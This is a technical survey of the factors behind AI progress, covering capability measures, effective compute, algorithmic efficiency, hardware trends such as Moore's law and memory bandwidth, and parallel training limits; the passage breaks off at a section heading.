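# What drives AI progress: chips, networked computers, algorithms, researchers and accumulated results

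## What it means to split AI progress into factors

AI systems have improved over the past decade because several inputs grew at the same time. Forecasters often name five: the speed of each computer chip, the number of chips working together, the efficiency of algorithms, the number of researchers, and the stock of earlier results they build on. Splitting progress into factors means estimating how fast each input grows and stating a rule for combining them. One reason to do this is to predict what happens if each new generation of chips brings a smaller gain in speed than the last. AI progress might slow down too, or the other four inputs might keep it going at much the same pace. The answer depends on both the growth rates and the rule, since a shortage of one input matters far more when the others cannot substitute for it.

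### Capability, compute and efficiency

Capability here means how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks. It is hard to track over time because models soon reach the top score on any single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. They assumed that a model's score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent and α sets its steepness for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models gives every model a comparable value of C, even if some were never tested on the same benchmark.

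The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a different measure, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On software tasks in 2025, the best systems had time horizons of about 2.5 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned. The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that C accounts for 85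 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Equal steps in C therefore correspond to multiplying the time horizon by equal factors, so progress that is linear in C is exponential in the time horizon. Anyone who claims that AI is slowing down therefore has to say which measure they are using. Any single number also hides what a model is unusually good or bad at. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their C would suggest, and worse on one that relies on images.

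Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute equals the speed each chip sustains, times the number of chips, times the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 100 days perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could do the same work in the same time with 40,000 chips half as fast, provided that the larger group wasted no more time waiting for data to pass between chips. Training compute also equals dollars spent times FLOP per dollar, a form most forecasters prefer because prices are easier to find than chip counts.

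Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute, so a method that reaches the same capability with half the compute is twice as efficient. In the paper's example, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Most such measurements also include gains from better training data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. It is the compute that a developer using the base year's algorithms would have needed for the same result.

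Ho and colleagues modelled how much capability a given increase in compute adds by fitting C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from scaling and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a constant training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to C, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This estimate is rough, because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families. The logarithmic form matters more than the exact value of k, because it means that steady gains in C require effective compute to keep multiplying.

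### Why growth factors multiply

Suppose that in one year chips become 1.5 times as fast, a developer uses twice as many of them for a run of the same length, and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute grows sixfold (1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6). In base-10 logarithms, the factors add (0.18 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.78), and each term is that factor's contribution to the year's growth. If chip speed then stopped improving, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year, or 0.60 in logarithms, about 77 percent of the former pace. To restore the old pace, the developer would have to triple the number of chips each year instead of doubling it.

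Economists describe such trade-offs with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For a power function Y = X^a, it is the exponent a. Effective compute has an elasticity of one with respect to each of its factors, so a one percent loss in chip speed and a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency cancel almost exactly. Capability also responds equally to compute and algorithms as long as both affect it only through their product. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this equality but acknowledge that it could fail because some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

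### Two levels

The multiplication above takes each growth rate as given. A fuller model has to account for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so it has two levels. At the first, capability depends on effective compute:

C = C(A × T)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. At the second level, research raises A:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency improves. R is research effort, which combines people, experiment compute (computing used to test ideas, not for the final training run of a released model) and AI systems that do research. The constant δ only fixes the units. The exponent λ, which is at most one, is called the duplication penalty because researchers who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if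 λ is 0.5.

The last term represents accumulated results, using the current level of efficiency, A, as a proxy for everything researchers have already learned. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, constant research effort yields constant exponential growth. If β is positive, each gain makes the next proportional gain harder, and at β = 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain. If β is negative, the growth rate rises with no additional effort. When β is between zero and one, the same effort produces larger absolute gains as A rises, but those gains grow proportionally less than A does. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found positive values of β in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

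Cunningham and colleagues take this second equation from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which the only research input is labour. Their broader R weights the growth of each input by its share of research spending. The weights are right if laboratories divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of progress, which is a strong assumption for a field that changes this fast.

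The five factors, and four more that the list of five omits, enter the model as follows.

| Input | First level: capability | Second level: growth of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | Part of T | Part of experiment compute, within R |
| Number of chips working together | Part of T | Part of experiment compute, within R |
| Algorithmic efficiency | A | The quantity that grows |
| Researchers | No direct role | Part of R |
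| Earlier results | Only through A | The term A^(1−β) |
| Data | A separate input, or part of A where better data saves compute | No direct role |
| Training time | Part of T | No direct role |
| Spending | Buys chips and data | Pays researchers, buys experiment compute |
| AI systems doing research | No direct role | Part of R |

Slower gains in chip speed immediately slow the growth of training compute. They can also slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency after a delay, because researchers can run fewer experiments than they otherwise would. The size of this second effect depends on whether more researchers or better-chosen experiments can make up for the missing compute.

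Inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model, fits the scheme badly. It affects measured capability, since many recent models score higher when they work longer on an answer, but T leaves it out. A model's score therefore partly reflects how much inference compute the tester was willing to pay for.

### From chess programs to effective compute

Attempts to separate the factors are older than today's language models. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at areas such as chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers and physics simulations. Her basic method was to subtract the probable contribution of faster hardware from total progress. Chess programs, for instance, had gained about fifty points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and hardware seemed to explain roughly half of that. Subtraction works here because Elo ratings are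 roughly logarithmic in speed, so each doubling of speed adds about the same number of points. Across the six areas, algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. Grace warned that her estimates probably lean high, because problems with fast, easily measured progress attract the most attention. She said little about inputs, because even for a one-person chess project it is hard to know how many hours went in or how many ideas came from elsewhere.

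Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed a structure for a model but did not estimate the numbers. He said a model should represent hardware, software that lets many machines work on one task, algorithms, human research effort and data. He also pointed out that faster hardware indirectly speeds up the search for algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments in a given time. This effect is the second chip entry in the table, and many later forecasts omit it.

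*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the decomposition to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute such a system would need with 2020 algorithms, then projected three trends towards that requirement: algorithmic progress, the price of computation and willingness to spend. In her projections, each trend improved at a steady rate and eventually levelled off. Her estimate of algorithmic progress drew on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has yet built.

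Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI development for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also multiplies factors together, but it models what makes them grow. It defines effective compute as software times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add up, and it leaves out data. Research spending improves software and hardware, with diminishing returns, and AI systems gradually take over part of the research. This is essentially the second level, applied to chips as well as algorithms. In the same year, Epoch AI published a simpler forecast that extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and algorithms directly, and contrasted it with models like Davidson's that try to explain those trends.

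The record of these forecasts shows how much one factor can matter. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, about 3.6 times a year, with the 10.7 times a year in Epoch AI's later figures. Over five years, that difference compounds to more than two hundredfold. Most of it came from algorithms, for which the post puts the expected gain at 30 percent a year and the actual gain at 200 percent. The 30 percent figure fits Cotra's forecast better than Davidson's, since Davidson's own summary had software already doubling about once a year. Cotra and Davidson's projections of spending and chip prices held up well.

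Reports from 2026 still use the same arithmetic, with varying confidence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the result, 11.25, down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year, and warn that the uncertainties compound as well. Bengio and colleagues list yearly growth rates for three drivers without multiplying them: about 5 times for the training compute of the largest models, 2 to 6 times for algorithmic efficiency and 2.5 times for the size of datasets. Multiplying the first two would give 10 to 30 times a year. Including the third would count some growth twice, since training on more data is one of the main ways developers use more compute.

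Multiplying the factors in this way assumes they are independent, and the second level gives a reason to doubt that. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from a decade when research teams and their supply of chips were both growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues' multiplication doesn't show what would happen to the 3 if the 1.5 fell towards 1.

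## How fast single chips are improving

The claim that hardware is slowing down can refer to at least seven quantities: clock speed, transistor density, cost per transistor, peak FLOP/s per chip, performance per dollar, performance per watt and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory). Clock speeds stopped rising two decades ago and transistors stopped getting cheaper around 2011, but since 2023 performance per dollar has grown faster than its long-run average rate. This is possible because designers have found ways to get more arithmetic out of transistors that improve slowly.

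### What happened to Moore's law

A chip holds billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, which he eventually put at once every two years. He was counting the transistors on a chip of whatever size made each transistor cheapest, so Moore's law was originally about price as well as size.

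Smaller transistors once brought higher speed too, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why. A transistor that switches on and off uses power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension and lower the voltage by a factor of k, capacitance also falls by k, V² falls by k² and the clock can run k times as fast, so the power per transistor falls by k². The area per transistor also falls by k². Under this relationship, called Dennard scaling, each square millimetre holds k² times as many transistors, running k times as fast, and gives off no more heat than before.

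Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which a transistor turns on, so voltages could no longer fall in step with transistor size. At a constant voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k and raising the clock speed by the same factor would multiply the heat per square millimetre by k², so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds. They have been flat since 2004, according to *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk. Even at a constant clock speed, each shrink multiplies the heat per square millimetre by k if every transistor stays active. Heat has therefore become a central limit on chips, and the energy per operation largely determines how many operations a chip can perform per second.

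Transistor density is still rising, but by less than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. Names such as "28 nanometre" and "4 nanometre" once referred to a real dimension on the chip. William Dally (2026), chief scientist at Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, pointed out in a *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture that those two names imply a sevenfold reduction, while the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold. The Asterisk article gave two reasons to expect shrinking to end around 2030. In silicon, random heat would start to flip switches with gates shorter than about 4 to 5 nanometres, and the light that prints circuits cannot resolve much finer detail. The semiconductor industry's roadmap has since moved one target, a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring wires) of 8 nanometres, from 2028 to 2033. Stacking transistors in layers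 would raise density without shrinking them, but it makes heat harder to remove.

Cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28-nanometre process, then rose, and at 3 nanometres was back to roughly its 2005 level, according to figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies cited by Asterisk. On these figures, Moore's law in its original sense ended about fifteen years ago. Finer patterns require light of shorter wavelength, and the most advanced machines that produce it are very expensive and made only by ASML in the Netherlands. Buyers of a faster AI chip today are paying for more transistors or for better use of them.

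### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Its growth does not appear to have slowed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts that growth at about 1.6 times a year since 2015, a doubling every year and a half. A separate Epoch AI estimate for the chips developers used in frontier training runs is lower, about 1.4 times a year since 2018. The different starting dates may explain part of the gap, since Nvidia's largest single jump came in 2017.

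In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference talk, Nvidia's Dally (2023) compared the company's 2012 chip, at about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100 of a decade later, at 4,000 trillion. He attributed the thousandfold gain to four factors. His 2026 lecture extended the comparison to the next generation, Blackwell, for a gain of 5,000 times over twelve years. Each factor's share in the table is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The 13 for complex instructions in the later comparison is the 5,000 divided by the other factors.

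| Source of gain | 2012 to H100 | Share | 2012 to Blackwell | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision numbers | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | about 13× | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Two dies in one package | none | 0% | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | | 5,000× | |

Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that a chip uses to represent each number. Graphics needed 32 bits, but neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, so Nvidia added support for 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit arithmetic. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles the throughput of the whole chip. This source of gains is nearly used up.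 Epoch AI sees little or no room below 4 bits, and even 1 bit is only two halvings away. Better encodings still help a little. Nvidia's 4-bit format gives each small group of numbers its own scale, which according to Dally makes it about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit format.

The gain from complex instructions comes from specialised circuits. Before doing arithmetic, a chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in Dally's figures. In 2012 a typical instruction performed one multiplication and one addition, which used 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was twenty times the energy used for arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia introduced the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies two small matrices in response to a single instruction. It performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 of overhead. This reduced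 the energy per operation from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14. Nvidia cannot repeat this gain, because the overhead has since fallen to about 11 percent of the energy used for arithmetic, and eliminating it would make a chip only 1.11 times as efficient.

Skipping zeros, or sparsity, doubles a chip's advertised speed when half of a network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are zero in a pattern the hardware recognizes. Developers who have not pruned their models to fit that pattern gain nothing. Dally lists sparser patterns as a future direction, so further speedups may be possible, but each would require removing more of the network.

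Smaller transistors contributed a factor of 2.5 over ten years and a factor of 3 over twelve, both just under 10 percent a year. Dally measured this contribution by performance per watt, which makes sense when heat limits a chip's speed.

The last factor is size. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, which limits the size of each piece of silicon, called a die. Blackwell joins two dies of the maximum size in one package, which Nvidia sells as a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip it makes for AI). Dally admitted that this was cheating a little. Nvidia can also join four dies, but each extra die adds cost and uses more power. An H100 already draws 700 watts, and a typical AI chip at full load now draws around 1,000.

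The headline figure is also generous because it counts an 8-bit operation, in a network that is half zeros, as equal to a 32-bit operation in 2012. With 16-bit numbers and no zeros to skip, the H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, a 250-fold gain over the decade. Excluding all gains from number formats and skipping zeros, the improvement is about 31-fold, or a factor of 1.4 a year.

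If smaller transistors were the only remaining source of improvement, the speed of a chip at a given power would grow by about 10 percent a year, compared with a doubling every year in Nvidia's headline series. That is a lower bound, because designers still have other options. Nvidia researchers built a test chip with the same generation of manufacturing process as the H100. It reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times Dally's figure for the H100. The comparison favours the test chip, which used 4-bit numbers, ran at its lowest voltage and had a circuit of only 0.15 square millimetres. Still, it suggests that better design can continue to improve chips.

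### Price and energy

For anyone with a fixed budget, performance per dollar matters more than the speed of one chip. Epoch AI measured it across 24 kinds of AI chip by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. This is close to the factor of 1.5 a year that Genewein and colleagues use in their projection.

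Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s, and then roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled every 2.5 years, which is about 32 percent a year. Three years of data that include only one change of chip generation are too short a record to show that this trend has sped up. They do count against a general slowdown, as does the fact that Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

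Epoch AI's method removes much of the gain from smaller number formats. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so halving the bits while doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. The 49 percent figure therefore depends less than Nvidia's thousandfold figure on shrinking number formats, a source of gains that is running out. Prices also distort the results, because Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, which include a large profit margin, but roughly the production cost for chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in these data, while the GB300 offers 2.3 times. If spending shifted from Nvidia's chips to Google's, the average would jump even if no chip had improved.

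Performance per watt has also kept rising, though the pace is less clear. Epoch AI gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29 percent a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies about 32 percent a year. Since performance per dollar has improved at a similar rate, the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat.

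Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated this limit for CMOS, the transistor technology that nearly all chips use. They added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the energy lost to leakage. Their central estimate was about 5 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency improves by 30 to 40 percent a year, chips would reach the limit in 16 to 20 years, around 2040. The estimate is uncertain, and progress could slow well before then, but it allows for far more improvement than the recent record of shrinking transistors would suggest.

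Today's chips use much of their energy to move data. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one of these numbers from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes 5 picojoules, and reading it from a separate memory chip takes 640. Fetching data less often can therefore save more energy than improving the multipliers.

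### When memory is the bottleneck

Chips' memory bandwidth has long grown more slowly than their arithmetic speed. Gholami and colleagues found in 2024 that arithmetic speed had roughly tripled and memory bandwidth had grown by a factor of 1.6 every two years, according to the cloud-computing company Akash Network. Engineers call the growing gap the memory wall.

The memory wall is easy to overestimate. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The Asterisk article calculated that it could grow at most threefold by 2030 if memory bandwidth kept to its old trend and developers refused to let the time spent on data transfers more than double. Developers have used both ways around the wall that the article named, stacked memory and algorithms that read memory less often. With stacks of memory beside the processor, bandwidth rose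 from 3.4 terabytes per second on an H100 to about 10 on a Blackwell GPU, in Dally's figures.

Memory matters most when a developer runs a trained model. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored context, and it does little arithmetic on each number it reads. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic capacity in FLOP/s as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it produces text up to 1.9 times as fast with one of Meta's Llama models, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture-capital firm Wing.

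Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. It adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Each simulated request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). By this measure, one GB300 performs as well as eight H200s, a much larger gap than in peak 8-bit arithmetic.

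In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the index to all the AI chips sold to date. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that their total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures how fast single chips improved. Dividing the first by the second gives the growth in agent capacity per unit of peak compute, which was about 1.8-fold. The main reason for this gain was Blackwell, which supplied half of the peak compute but 73 percent of the agent capacity.

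That pace is unlikely to last. Epoch AI's model predicts only a 2.2-fold gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. The index also measures potential rather than actual performance, because it doesn't account for how mature the software is. In a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput the index predicted.

Nvidia's own figures are far higher. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Vera Rubin system does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a GB300 system. This isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's figure, which is a modelled gain per GPU, because Nvidia reports the best result it measured for a whole system at equal power. Vendors' ratios may also be large because their benchmarks require a minimum speed. In an earlier comparison, Nvidia claims that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as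 many agents per megawatt as the H200, counting only agents that the system answers at a required speed. Near the highest speed the older hardware can reach, the number of agents it supports falls towards zero, so the ratio can become almost arbitrarily large.

Specifications can also understate how much a chip has improved. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* calculated from specifications that the GB300 could deliver at most 1.25 times the GB200's performance per dollar, but measured up to 2.31 times. The GB300's larger memory let engineers divide a big model among the chips in a way that did not fit on the GB200. A smooth trend in FLOP/s or bandwidth does not show when memory becomes large enough for such a change. Bandwidth is also a poor guide for comparing different chip designs. In Epoch AI's data, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips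 shipped has grown 4.1 times a year, but that series counts only external memory. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, Groq's chips use no external memory, yet their on-chip memory moves data about 15 times as fast as a B200's external memory.

The right measure therefore depends on the work. Sustained FLOP/s is still the closest fit for training compute (T in the two-level model), because training processes many examples at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each number it reads. Running agents depends more on memory, as do research experiments in which a model generates long answers and learns from them, so chip progress may speed up such experiments more than FLOP/s would indicate.

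### Where one machine ends

All of these rates are measured per chip, which is becoming an arbitrary unit. Large models have long been too big for one chip. In 2023 Dally estimated that it took 20 GPUs to hold one copy of GPT-4's parameters. Nvidia now sells a rack, the NVL72, that links 72 Blackwell GPUs with short electrical cables, letting each exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second. Nvidia credits part of the GB300's claimed twentyfold advantage over the H200 to this 72-GPU design, and part to software that spreads a model across the chips and lets them exchange data while they calculate.

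The measured improvement in hardware depends on whether one counts by die, GPU or rack. Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain per GPU is 2,500-fold per die, and it would look vastly larger per rack, because a rack holds 144 dies. The choice of unit changes how much of the growth in training compute a forecaster attributes to faster chips and how much to using more of them. It does not change a training run's total compute, provided the forecaster uses the same unit to measure speed and to count machines. A forecast that treats a rack as one machine will credit hardware speed with gains that come from wiring chips together, and those gains can continue for a time even if transistors stop improving.

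## Many chips working on one training run

Extra chips can make up for slower ones only if they can all work on the same model at the same time. That takes a network fast enough for the chips to keep exchanging results, so one training run can use far fewer chips than exist.

At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Each company has a fraction of these chips, spread over many sites, and uses much of its share to serve customers or run experiments. A cluster is a group of chips at one site that share a fast local network. The largest sites in 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the world total. By November 2026 the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's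 Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. These figures measure computing capacity, so part of the increase comes from faster chips.

Some training runs use chips at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such runs, distinguishes large cloud companies that link several of their own clusters from communities that train a model together over the internet. The companies can lay private optical fibre between their sites, while the communities have to use ordinary connections.

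### Three sources of growth

With each chip's sustained speed split into peak speed and utilization, training compute has four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain during the run. For example, a site with a combined peak of 10^21 FLOP/s, roughly that of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, would perform about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent utilization.

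Epoch AI fitted a growth rate to three of these quantities, using the largest models by training compute since 2018. The logarithms again give each factor's share of the growth.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.228 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.185 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.149 | 27% |
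| Product | 3.65× | | 0.562 | |

The product is lower than the 4.17-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. Utilization has probably contributed little. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7 percent of the growth. The shares also depend somewhat on which models one counts. Among the five largest models at any given time, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth.

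Faster chips were therefore the smallest of the three sources. If chips had kept their 2018 speed and the other two sources had grown as they did, training compute would still have grown about 2.6-fold a year. Those two sources have their own limits, which come from how a training run works.

### How chips divide the work

In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of tokens, compute a gradient (the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error) and update the weights. The next step uses the updated weights, so it normally can't start until the update is finished.

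*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyses four ways to divide a training step among chips. In the table, n is the number of parts, P the number of parameters (weights) in the model, B the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of blocks of layers, and d and f the two widths of each block.

| Method | What each part holds | What the parts exchange | Numbers sent per step |
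|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients | 2P(n − 1) |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results passed from one group of layers to the next | 2Bd(n − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results within each layer | About 8BL√(dfn) |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts, subnetworks that each process only some tokens | Tokens on their way to an expert | 2Bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

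With data parallelism, each copy of the model computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the copies then average their gradients. To do this, each copy receives about two numbers per parameter at every step, or about 200 billion numbers for a model with 100 billion parameters. Adding copies hardly changes this amount, but it shrinks each copy's share of the batch.

Pipeline parallelism sends much less data but leaves chips idle, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. Developers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into m smaller pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. For 16 stages, that is 48 percent with 16 pieces and 9 percent with 160. Newer schedules can fill the idle time by postponing part of the gradient calculation, though they still need about two pieces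 per stage.

Tensor parallelism exchanges data inside every layer, so it needs the fastest links, such as those inside Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

Large runs combine all these methods because each adds more overhead the more heavily developers use it. In a simplified case that counts only network traffic, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a cluster with 16 times as many chips should use four times as much tensor parallelism, twice as much data parallelism and twice as much pipeline parallelism.

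However developers combine the methods, each chip gets a smaller piece of the work as the cluster grows, and chips process small pieces less efficiently. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so it has to multiply matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. With smaller matrices, it spends part of its time waiting for memory, even if the network between chips is perfect.

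### Amdahl's law and the critical batch size

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the maximum speed-up that extra processors can bring to a fixed job. If a fraction s of the work is serial, meaning it must happen in order, N chips finish the job at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one chip. When 1 percent of the work is serial, 1,000 chips give a speed-up of 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91. With 10,000 chips the speed-up is only about 99, and it can't exceed 100 however many chips are used. A group of 100,000 chips can reach half its ideal speed-up only if at most about one part in 100,000 of the work is serial.

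Training can use clusters of that size because developers usually use the extra chips to train larger models on more data, which adds work that chips can do in parallel. Training steps still have to run in order, as do the layers within each step. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point.

A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate more precise, and the run needs about half as many steps for the same total number of tokens. Once the estimate is already precise, a larger batch mostly repeats information. The critical batch size marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use the formula

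D = D_min (1 + B/B_crit)

where D is the number of training tokens needed to reach a given error with batch size B, D_min is the smallest number that would do, and B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of steps is D/B. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times larger requires 11 times the minimum number of tokens, 5.5 times as many as before, and saves only 45 percent of the steps. Past the critical size, developers are therefore paying a lot of compute for a little time.

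The number of chips future runs can use depends largely on how fast the critical batch size grows. Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size rises with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. An earlier study with a different training set-up found nearly the same exponent. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites other work from 2025 that also attributes the growth mainly to the number of tokens.

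The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly at different points in training, then retrained a one-billion-parameter model, starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the critical size grew. The model reached a slightly lower error than the original with 43 percent fewer steps. Developers can therefore parallelize a run more without wasting tokens, though this result comes from a model far smaller than frontier models.

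### How large a run can get

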